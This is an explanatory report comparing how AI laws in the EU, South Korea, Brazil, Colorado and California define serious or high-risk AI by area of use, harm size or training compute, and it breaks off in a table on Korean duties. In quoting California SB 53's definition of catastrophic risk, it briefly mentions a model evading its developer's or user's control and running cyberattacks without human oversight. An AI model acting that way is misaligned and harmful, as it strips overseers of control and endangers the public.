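# AI laws that define seriousness by area of use: the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Colorado

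## Three ways a law can decide which AI is serious

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) set rules for software that predicts, recommends, decides or generates content, and most define AI very broadly. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers any "electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). That wording arguably covers a spam filter, a program that scores loan applicants and one that helps to run a nuclear plant. Requiring the same paperwork for all three would burden the makers of spam filters for no good reason, so AI laws usually put strict duties on some systems and light duties or none on the rest.

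According to a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, a company with what the EU calls high-risk AI has to run a risk management system, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs and arrange for human oversight. Korean companies have similar duties for what their law calls high-impact AI, including a plan for explaining the system's results to people.

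These duties usually fall on two parties. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work or business. If a software firm sells a loan-scoring program to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under Colorado's statute, which calls the provider a "developer", the software firm has to tell the bank what the program is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it falls short, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The bank has to tell applicants that it uses the program, explain a refusal within 30 days, offer a human review on request where that is commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years.

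A company can also fall between the two roles. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported a warning from Kang Ji-won, a lawyer who spoke at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026. If a Korean bank builds its own loan-scoring program and uses it only in-house, it provides loans to its customers but provides AI to nobody. It could therefore argue that the Act does not apply to it and that it need not tell applicants that a machine scored them. Kang said the legislature should rule out this reading, but did not claim that it is correct.

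Legislators have defined serious AI by its area of use, by the size of the harm it could cause, and by the power of the model.

### The area list

An area list marks an AI system as serious because people use it in a named field or for a named task. Hiring is a standard entry. Annex III of the EU's AI Act covers employment and the management of workers. The Korean Act names employment and loan assessments, and employment is one of the seven domains in Colorado's statute, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). A firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants can tell that these lists cover it without knowing how much damage the program might do. The size of the underlying model doesn't affect whether a system is covered.

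Most lists come with a second test that a system in a listed area must meet before the strict duties apply. In Korea the system must also have the potential for a significant impact on human life, safety or fundamental rights. In the EU a provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if, under certain conditions, it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must still document that assessment before selling the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left this duty in place. In Colorado the program's output must affect the outcome of a decision and be more than a trivial factor in it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026).

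### The harm threshold

A harm threshold marks AI as serious by the size of the harm it could cause. The clearest example is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025. The bill's definition of "catastrophic risk", in the copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in a database of AI laws, has several parts. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with one of the most advanced models will materially contribute to one of two results:

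- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- property damage or property loss of "more than one billion dollars"

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model did at least one of the following: gave expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes some risks regardless of their size, such as those from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

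The deaths must come from a "single incident," so the definition would not apply to a model that contributed to sixty deaths over a year in sixty unconnected accidents, even though the total passes fifty.

The numbers are a drafting choice. In July 2025 a committee of the California Assembly (2025) analysed a version of the same bill that set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By September the figure for people had dropped to 50. Nothing about the technology explains why a disaster with 70 victims should be outside the definition in July and inside it in September. Any harm threshold is arbitrary in this way, as speed limits are, but a legislature has to pick some number.

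### The capability threshold

A capability threshold classifies a model as serious based on its abilities or a stand-in for them. These thresholds matter mainly for general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. SB 53 uses the similar term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

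The direct way to apply such a threshold is to test the model, for example to see whether it can give a novice expert-level help with a chemical weapon. These tests need a finished model and testers skilled enough to draw out what it can do. California leaves the testing to the companies, requiring the largest frontier developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish how they assess them.

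The legislators used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which models count as frontier models. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. Under SB 53, a foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many.

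The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. It excludes the operations a finished model performs when it answers questions.

Training compute is used as a proxy for general ability because models trained with more of it have tended to be better at a wide range of tasks, and because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. SB 53 covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute to meet its threshold, as well as one that already has.

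SB 53 uses a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers, and reserves the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers covered developers must assess. A harm threshold could in principle also decide which developers are covered, but every developer would first have to estimate whether its model might kill fifty people to learn whether the law applied to it.

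### Where the methods disagree

A badly biased program that ranks job applicants could wrongly push 100,000 people to the bottom of its rankings over several years. That would be a serious injustice, and a list of areas that includes hiring is well suited to catching it. But the program could never kill fifty people, and because its harm is spread over 100,000 small decisions, no single incident would come near SB 53's definition, even if someone put a dollar value on the lost wages.

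A general-purpose model could help a malicious user make a biological weapon, but none of the eight areas in the EU's Annex III or Colorado's seven domains covers weapons. Korea's list includes nuclear materials and facilities, but only their safe management and operation, so it would cover an AI system in a plant's control room but not a chat assistant that explained bomb design to a stranger. Colorado also explicitly excludes general-purpose language models, as the National Law Review notes, as long as nobody has configured or marketed them for consequential decisions and the terms of use forbid that purpose.

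A third hypothetical separates harm from compute. The model has the same dangerous ability, but its developer trained it more cheaply.

| Hypothetical system | In a listed area? | Could it exceed SB 53's harm figures? | Above 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks job applicants, small model | Yes | No | No |
| General-purpose model that can help make a weapon, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |
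| General-purpose model with the same ability, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | No |

California's legislators considered the case in the last row. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### What a drafter gains and gives up

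The area list seems predictable, since a firm can read it before writing any code, but the second test makes it somewhat less so. According to 김, Kang complained that Korean firms have to judge both the field and the size of the risk, and get stuck on both. Loan screening and hiring are on the list, but it is less clear whether insurance pricing, automated investing and other personnel decisions are. And if an employee makes the final decision after glancing at an AI score, someone has to work out how much the score influenced it. A compute threshold avoids most of these questions, because a developer can compare its training compute with a fixed number. A harm threshold is much less predictable, since applying it means forecasting an event that may never have happened before.

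A regulator can often use the provider's own brochures and contracts to show that a product belongs on an area list. But EU classification depends heavily on intended purpose, the use for which the provider says a system is meant, so a provider has some room to avoid the strict class by how it describes the system. The July amendments partly address this for safety components in products. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. It also counts if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. Colorado's Attorney General has taken a different approach, proposing in draft rules of October 2026 that certain outputs count as having materially influenced a decision unless the company shows otherwise.

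Harm is easy to prove after a disaster but very hard to prove beforehand, when the evidence is mostly the developer's own risk assessment. Words such as "foreseeable" and "materially contribute" are also open to dispute. Compute can be measured exactly, but the developer holds the records privately. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's compute definition every year, and one criterion is whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

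Updating is easiest where the legislature has delegated the power to amend the list of areas. The European Commission can amend Annex III, according to the current text reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the Korean government can add areas by presidential decree. Someone still has to notice a new use before it can be added. Compute thresholds need more frequent review because they can end up covering too few models or too many. When the Korean Act took effect in January 2026, its separate safety duties for high-performance AI depended on criteria that included training compute, and officials believed that no model in Korea or abroad met them, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. California's threshold of 10^26 could cover too many models if computing becomes cheap enough for ordinary ones to pass it. The Department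 of Technology must therefore recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. That review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so its figures of 50 people and $1 billion will probably stay the same until legislators revisit them.

The area list seems the weakest of the three methods for rare but very large harms, though it still helps. The Korean list includes energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities, where a failure could kill many people. But a list handles dangers that belong to no particular field badly, because a general-purpose model acquires its abilities before anyone has decided what to use it for. A harm threshold names the large harm directly but gives little help in spotting it early. A compute threshold applies early enough, but it catches some harmless models and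 misses some dangerous ones. A drafter who worries about both biased hiring and engineered pandemics probably needs more than one method, and the EU and Korea both have separate rules for powerful models alongside their lists.

### Four texts built on area lists

The four main examples of the area list were at very different stages as December 2026 began.

- European Union: Annex III of the AI Act is in force as a list, but the July amendments postponed the strict duties for systems on it to 2 December 2027.
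- South Korea: the AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before any penalties, and a set of follow-up amendments took effect on 21 July, as reported in Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).
- Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 has passed the Senate but is not law, and on 5 November 2026 it was still waiting for a committee opinion in the Chamber of Deputies, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).
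- Colorado: a statute signed on 14 May 2026 replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before that Act ever took effect, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. In late October the rules under it were not yet final, and a federal court order was holding back enforcement by the Attorney General.

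## The European Union: Annex III of the AI Act

Annex III is the oldest of the four lists. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, set out the thinking behind it in its February 2020 *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, more than four years before the AI Act became law as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

### From risky sectors to risky uses

In the White Paper the Commission proposed strict rules only for AI that met two conditions. The system had to be used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the Commission wanted the law to list every such sector. The use itself also had to be risky. A fault in a hospital's appointment software would not normally endanger patients, so the software would escape the strict rules even though hospitals belong to a risky sector.

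Hiring fits this scheme badly, because every sector hires people. A supermarket chain can reject applicants as unfairly as a hospital can, but nobody would list supermarkets as a dangerous sector. The Commission therefore made exceptions for recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, for instance by their faces), which would count as high-risk in any sector.

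When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it dropped the sector condition and instead listed uses under eight headings. A few of the headings, such as law enforcement, still look like sectors, but employment and biometrics apply across the whole economy. The proposal also had separate tiers for "unacceptable" and "limited" risks, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law.

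The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, kept the eight headings through three years of negotiation but changed the uses listed under them. They added safety components in digital infrastructure, the pricing of life and health insurance, the detection of cheating in exams, and systems meant to influence elections. They removed police tools for detecting deepfakes. They also added a set of exemptions in Article 6(3). Under the final Act, a listed system is high-risk unless its provider finds that an exemption applies, whereas the White Paper would have applied the strict rules only when both the sector and the use were risky.

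### The eight areas

The version in force since 27 July 2026, which Eduverse reproduces, has 25 entries under the eight headings.

| Area | Uses that Annex III names | What the entries leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Remote identification of people; sorting people by sensitive traits that the system infers; emotion recognition | Checking that someone is who they claim to be |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Anything that is not a safety component |
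| 3. Education and vocational training | Admission and assignment to institutions; marking; judging what level of education a person should get; detecting cheating in tests | |
| 4. Employment | Recruitment, including targeted job adverts and the filtering of applications; decisions on terms, promotion and dismissal; allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits; monitoring performance | |
| 5. Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits and health care; credit scoring; risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance; sorting emergency calls, dispatching help and triaging emergency patients | Detection of financial fraud |
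| 6. Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; risk of offending; profiling in investigations | Predicting a person's offending from profiling alone |
| 7. Migration and borders | Polygraphs; risk assessment of people entering the EU; examining asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people | Verification of travel documents |
| 8. Justice and democracy | Helping judges to research and apply the law; influencing elections or how people vote | Tools for campaign logistics |

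Most of the entries in Annex III concern an institution that judges, sorts or watches people, and they guard against unfair or mistaken judgments. Nine of the 25 deal only with police or borders. Physical danger is the main concern only in the entries on infrastructure and emergency services.

The headings on biometrics, law enforcement and migration apply only to uses that the law otherwise permits, and the Act itself bans some uses in these areas. Emotion recognition in a shop would be high-risk, but in workplaces and schools it has been illegal since 2 February 2025, with limited exceptions (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The sixth row omits a practice because the Act bans it outright.

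The list covers AI systems in energy and water only if they are safety components in the management and operation of the supply. The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that come before its articles, give water pressure monitoring as an example. Software that sets electricity tariffs or schedules repair crews would normally fall outside the entry, even if it runs in the same control room as a safety component. The recitals also exclude components used only for cybersecurity, such as a program that watches a grid operator's network for intruders.

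Annex III covers eligibility for public health care, health insurance and emergency triage, but not diagnosis or treatment. AI used for those can be high-risk under Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, which apply to goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Product law must also require an outside body to check that product before sale. Software that looks for tumours on scans will usually qualify, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. A general chat assistant that people ask about their symptoms falls under neither annex, as long as its provider does not present it as a medical tool.

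### Classifying one system, step by step

A software firm that sells universities a program for handling student applications has to work out whether the program is high-risk, and nobody has to approve its answer in advance.

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for companies, begins with whether the software is an AI system, then turns to its intended purpose. Under the Act, the intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. If the provider advertises a program for ranking university applicants, that is its intended purpose. *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports that under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines this holds even if no university uses the ranking, and that the program stays in the high-risk class even if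 a human takes the final decision.

A customer can also make a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose. If a university instructs a general chat assistant to rank its applicants, the university becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and takes on all the duties of one. Under the July 2026 wording in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the assistant's developer must then supply information and technical access, unless the developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer of a general-purpose assistant can therefore pass most of the burden to its customers with a sentence in its terms of use.

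Next the firm compares the purpose with Annex III. Admission to educational institutions is the first entry under the third heading, so Article 6(2) makes the program high-risk unless an exemption applies. Article 6(3) takes a listed system out of the class if it does not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". That holds where the system does any one of these things:

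- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates among the applications.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished, such as the wording of a letter that an admissions officer wrote.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as an officer who has suddenly become much harsher, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
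- It prepares the ground for one of the listed assessments, for example by translating foreign school certificates.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever exemption it might otherwise meet. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or economic situation. A program that ranks applicants by their grades and essays does this, so it is high-risk even if the firm describes the ranking as preparation for a human decision. The same is true of nearly any program that scores job candidates or borrowers. The exemptions therefore apply mostly to clerical software. They also cover few safety components in infrastructure, since three of the four conditions are written for systems that assist human work or a human decision.

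If the firm still concludes that some version of its program is exempt, perhaps one that only removes duplicates, it must document its assessment before selling the program, give the document to national authorities on request, and register the program in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. Parliament and the Council kept it, writing in the July 2026 regulation that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they deleted two items from the required entry, including the short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption. The public will be able to see which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks its program meets that condition.

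### Where severity comes in

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The steps above do not require anyone to estimate either one. The firm compares its own brochure with a list and checks four conditions, which describe how much a system contributes to a decision but do not measure how bad a wrong decision would be.

Article 6(3) opens by mentioning a "significant risk of harm", but it is not obvious how this relates to the four conditions. An emergency call centre might use AI to merge duplicate reports of the same accident. Annex III lists sorting emergency calls, and merging duplicates looks like a narrow procedural task, but if the program merges reports of two different accidents, nobody sends an ambulance to the second. Under the article, the exemption "shall apply" where any of the conditions holds, which suggests that the program is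 exempt. A judge could instead reason that a system with a significant risk of killing someone never qualified for the exemption. This second reading seems more sensible, though the first seems closer to the text. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledges in the draft guidelines, which are not binding.

Severity does matter at two other stages. Legislators loosely considered it when they chose the 25 entries, and once a system is in the class, its provider must run a risk management process in which probability and severity determine what precautions are reasonable. But the class itself isn't graded by severity. A program that flags cheating in a vocational school's tests is in the same class as one that dispatches ambulances. The provider of a system outside the list has none of these duties, however much harm the system could do,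 unless product law brings it in.

### Adding a use, and adding an area

Article 7 lets the Commission change Annex III by a delegated act, a measure that it adopts under a power that Parliament and the Council have lent it. The Commission may add a use if the new systems are intended for one of the eight existing areas and if their risk is at least equal to that of systems already on the list. Here probability and severity finally become something that somebody must assess. The Commission has to take eleven criteria into account, among them:

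- how widely people use the system or are likely to, and how far it acts on its own
- the harm that it has already caused, or the significant concerns that it has raised
- the possible extent of the harm, including its intensity and the number of people it could affect
- whether the people affected can realistically opt out, and how weak their position is against the deployer
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
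- the benefits of the system, and the protection that other EU law already gives

The article sets no weights or minimum figure, and it doesn't specify which of the listed systems is the benchmark. If the benchmark is the least dangerous one, perhaps a program that places targeted job adverts, the threshold is low. If it is an average of the list, the Commission would have to compare harms as different as a lost place at university and a failed water supply.

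Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. The Commission may also remove a use if the systems no longer pose significant risks and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. It may add or loosen one of the four exemption conditions where there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems are harmless, but it must delete a condition where such evidence shows that protection requires it.

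The Commission can add uses within the eight areas of Annex III, but it cannot add a ninth area. Annex III has no entry for private renting, but its fifth area covers access to essential private services, and the Act's recitals mention housing as an essential service, so the Commission could probably add tenant screening on its own. If companion chatbots for lonely teenagers turned out to do serious psychological harm, however, none of the eight areas would fit, and Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law.

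*Article 112*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of uses needs amending. The Commission must also report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to extend the headings or add new ones. In its first yearly review, in 2026, the Commission left the headings out of scope, giving the 2028 deadline as the reason.

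### How well the list sorts real systems

In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. Nobody had yet tried to classify a large number of real systems under the rules.

appliedAI, an organisation in Munich that helps companies to adopt AI, made such an attempt in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It took 106 AI systems from business functions such as human resources, customer service, accounting and legal work, and classified each under the law as then drafted. It placed 18 per cent in the high-risk class and 42 per cent outside it. For the remaining 40 per cent, about 42 systems, it could not tell. The true share in the sample therefore lay anywhere between 18 and 58 per cent, and even the bottom of that range exceeds the top of the Commission's. The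 unclear cases came mainly from critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

The study doesn't show that the Commission was wrong. appliedAI drew its sample from companies, not at random from all AI, and business software includes more hiring and credit tools than a sample with games and photo filters would. Its classifiers also worked from drafts, before the exemptions were final and before any official guidance existed, so some of the 40 per cent would be easier to place today. Repeating the exercise on the July 2026 text would be more informative than either number.

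The size of the unclear group is still a problem for an area list, which is supposed to be predictable. People whose job was to understand the draft could not classify two systems in five. One of the phrases that caused trouble was "safety component". In the recitals to the July 2026 regulation, the legislators conceded that the old definition of the phrase did not give providers "the necessary clarity" and risked extending the high-risk class further than the risks justified.

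### The changes of 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, mainly postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I to 2 August 2028. It did not change the list in Annex III or the Commission's powers under Article 7. Legislators explained in the recitals that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed to tie the start to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, so Legal 500 advises companies not to count on a further delay. The classification rules are also postponed, so a provider that claims an exemption has no duty to document it until December 2027.

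A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the start date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives a vendor of hiring software a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve the product. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

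The regulation did change one classification rule, the meaning of "safety component", on which the whole infrastructure entry depends. A new paragraph 1a in Article 6 excludes AI that serves solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety, but a new paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a water company might use AI to run its pumps when electricity is cheap, which is performance optimisation. If a malfunction could lower the pressure so far that dirty water seeped into the pipes, paragraph 1b applies and the program is a safety component. Paragraph 1b may also cover some of the pure cybersecurity tools that the older recitals exclude, since an article outranks a recital.

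Paragraph 1b brings the infrastructure entry closer to a harm threshold than anything else in Annex III, because it depends on what would happen if the system failed. It sets no minimum number of people harmed, and one person's injury would presumably be enough. Providers can also now dispute whether a failure "would endanger" people, which depends on the customer's backups, alarms and staff and so differs from one waterworks to the next.

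The regulation narrowed the high-risk class for products in two ways. A product that needs an outside check only because of an issue such as radio interference no longer makes its AI high-risk. Machinery has moved to the part of Annex I where most of the Act's own requirements do not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

The regulation also put the AI Office, a body inside the Commission, in charge of supervising systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group of companies develops both. For example, if the developer of a general-purpose model sold a recruitment tool built on it, the AI Office would check whether the developer had classified the tool correctly. National authorities still supervise the infrastructure systems in Annex III, those for the administration of justice, and those that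 police, border authorities and banks provide. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and do not depend on Annex III.

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission released a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. The consultation was extended from 23 June to 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. In September the Commission still referred to the guidelines as a draft in its checklist.

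The consultation on the guidelines closed four days before the new paragraphs on safety components took effect, so the final version will have to cover provisions that were not yet in force when people commented. National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines. Secure Privacy advises companies that depart from them to keep a file explaining why, which seems right even though the guidelines are not law.

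### Too wide, too leaky, too rigid

Some critics say the list is too wide, and others say it is too narrow. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a speech in September 2025 that the EU should pause the rules on high-risk AI until it better understood their drawbacks. Much of the argument that the list is too wide concerns its flat structure, which places the same duties on every high-risk system. A small firm whose program marks vocational tests has to meet all of them, although a mistake in its program might only mean that a student has to resit a test. The law's defenders answer that Article 6(3) already exempts systems with little influence on decisions, and that a wrong mark can decide someone's career. The appliedAI figures give the complaint some support, and the postponement partly met Draghi's demand, but neither helps settle whether a particular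 entry belongs on the list.

Civil society groups made the opposite complaint about Article 6(3). In September 2023 more than a hundred of them, including the network European Digital Rights, called on legislators to delete the exemptions because companies with a commercial interest in the outcome would decide whether the strict rules applied to them. Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have required providers claiming an exemption to notify the authorities, who would have had three months to object. The final Act has no such waiting period. Its safeguards against wrongly claimed exemptions are the profiling rule, the documentation, the registration and the power of national authorities to reclassify a system after it is on sale.

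The profiling rule is the strongest of these safeguards, since it keeps most of the systems that the groups were worried about from being exempted. Registration became weaker when legislators dropped the summary of the grounds for exemption from the entry. To find wrongly exempted systems, an authority will have to request providers' assessments, and it will need some reason to pick one provider over another.

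Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, criticised the Act as rigid in *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. She argued that the Act's claim to be based on risk was largely illusory. The proposal gave no reviewable criteria for why these uses were on the list and others were not, and it let the Commission add uses only within the existing areas. Article 7 now has a longer set of criteria, but they apply to additions, and the original entries did not have to meet them. The Commission still cannot add uses outside the existing areas.

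A reasonable argument for that limit is that a new area could impose expensive duties on an entire industry, and many people would want elected legislators, not the Commission, to make that decision. Legislators can also move quickly when they agree. The Commission proposed the 2026 changes in November 2025, and by July 2026 Parliament and the Council had passed them, along with a new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, a subject that had become urgent only after the Act was written. But the ban came after such images were already widespread, and the harm was visible, easy to describe and had few defenders. Legislators may be slower to act on a danger that few people have yet seen, and the next scheduled occasion to propose a new area is the report due in August 2028.

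## South Korea: high-impact AI in the AI Basic Act

Unlike the European Commission, the South Korean government can add a whole area to its list by decree, without a vote in parliament. By September 2026 it had not done so, and the detailed rules it had written mainly reduced the number of systems the existing list covers.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect about thirteen months later. More of the Act promotes the AI industry than regulates it. The strict duties are only in Articles 33 to 35 and apply to systems that meet the definition of high-impact AI in Article 2(4). The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

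### The list in Article 2(4)

A system is high-impact AI if people use it in a listed area and it may significantly affect, or endanger, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The ten areas, shortened from CSET's translation, are:

- (a) the supply of energy
- (b) the production of drinking water
- (c) the provision and use of health care services
- (d) the development and use of medical devices, including digital ones
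- (e) the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities
- (f) the analysis of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
- (g) judgments or evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments"
- (h) the main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
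- (i) decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service or what it costs
- (j) the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary education

Eight of the ten entries use a definition from another Korean statute. For example, "energy" has the meaning given in the Energy Act, so a firm can look up what that area covers. The two entries without such a reference are (f), on police use of biometrics, and (g), on judgments about individuals.

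Entry (g) is the loosest. The lawyer Lee Geun-woo (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, considers it the broadest on the list because "such as" leaves room for staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting. On his reading, even a car parts maker comes under (g) if it uses AI to screen job applicants.

In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), the law professor Sangchul Park divides the list into uses that affect people's rights and uses that affect their safety. The rights group includes hiring, credit, public services, education, access to health care and criminal justice. The safety group includes energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities and transport. Physical danger therefore has a much larger place in the Korean list than in Annex III. Unlike the EU's Act, the Korean Act bans no uses outright.

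Clause (k), which follows the ten listed areas, is an open clause for other areas with a significant impact on life, physical safety and basic rights, "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". It has no criteria comparable to the eleven that the Commission must consider before it adds a use to Annex III, and the National Assembly has no built-in right to object. The Korean government could list companion chatbots within months if they turned out to harm teenagers badly. It could also list an industry that had done little harm, and the main check would be the ordinary consultation on draft decrees.

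The second test is significant impact or danger. The Act doesn't specify how many people a system must affect, or how badly, for its impact to count as significant. A firm with a system in one of the ten areas must judge this itself, with help from the ministry's guideline.

### A Canadian term

Korean legislators took the term "high-impact" from Canada, according to Park. Canada's AI and Data Act, part of a larger digital bill called Bill C-27, would have regulated "high-impact" systems. The bill lapsed when the Canadian parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025.

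The Korean ministry began work on an AI law after a national strategy of December 2019. A subcommittee of the National Assembly approved a merged bill in February 2023, but it included a principle of allowing new AI first and regulating it later. Civil society groups opposed the principle, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024. The next Assembly had nineteen new bills and merged them into one on 26 November 2024. In the merged bill, legislators replaced the EU's term, "high-risk AI", with "high-impact AI", the term used in a Canadian bill that died about six weeks later.

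Park gives no reason for the change. The change itself had little legal effect, since the definition still covers systems that may "pose a risk" to life, safety or rights, but it may have made the law harder to understand. Lee Geun-woo writes that firms meeting the term for the first time cannot tell whether it means dangerous AI, applies only to large companies, or covers AI that they buy but don't build.

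### From self-assessment to duties

Article 33 requires a firm to check whether its system is high-impact before offering it to anyone. A firm that sells a program for scoring job applicants can easily tell that the program falls in a listed area, because entry (g) covers employment, but the second test is harder to apply.

The ministry published a draft guideline on this test in September 2025. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, a company should consider how essential the rights at stake are and how far the AI raises the risk to them. The company may also weigh the system's benefits and whether society accepts it, which an EU provider cannot do when it classifies its own system.

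The ministry issued the final guideline in January 2026. In a 2026 explanation of it for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Andrew Eichen lists further factors for decisions about individuals: whether life or safety is at issue, whether the decision greatly changes someone's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm. How much a human contributes also matters. Lee Geun-woo compares a program that corrects spelling mistakes in CVs with one that scores and ranks applicants. Both belong to the area of hiring, but the spelling program only assists the recruiter, while the ranking program in effect decides who is rejected.

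A firm that is unsure whether its AI is high-impact may ask the ministry for confirmation. Firms have been able to apply online since 22 January 2026, but they must first reach their own view, and they must attach a product description and an overview of the training data. The ministry may consult a specialist committee. According to Lee Geun-woo, firms should allow for the wait in their launch schedules, because a reply takes considerable time and the ministry can extend the period. The ministry's support desk gives free advice but does not rule on individual cases.

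Eichen describes a formal confirmation as administrative guidance that does not bind the courts, so a firm with a favourable answer could in principle still lose a lawsuit. A firm that decides on its own that its system is not high-impact should write down its reasons, because otherwise it cannot prove that it carried out the check. Korea has no public register of these decisions, so outsiders generally cannot see which firms have claimed that their systems are not high-impact.

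Article 34 applies to high-impact systems. The Act places its duties on "AI business operators", which are either developers or AI-using operators. Developers build AI and provide it to others, while AI-using operators offer products or services using a developer's AI. The Act gives both the same list of duties, and the ministry's guidelines divide the work between them. The table is based on Eichen's account.

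| Duty in Article 34 | Developer | AI-using operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Finds and treats risks from design, data and training | Finds and treats risks in the actual setting, drawing on incidents and complaints |
| Plan for explaining results | Documents how the system works and what data went into it | Decides who gets an explanation, when and how, and publishes the main points |
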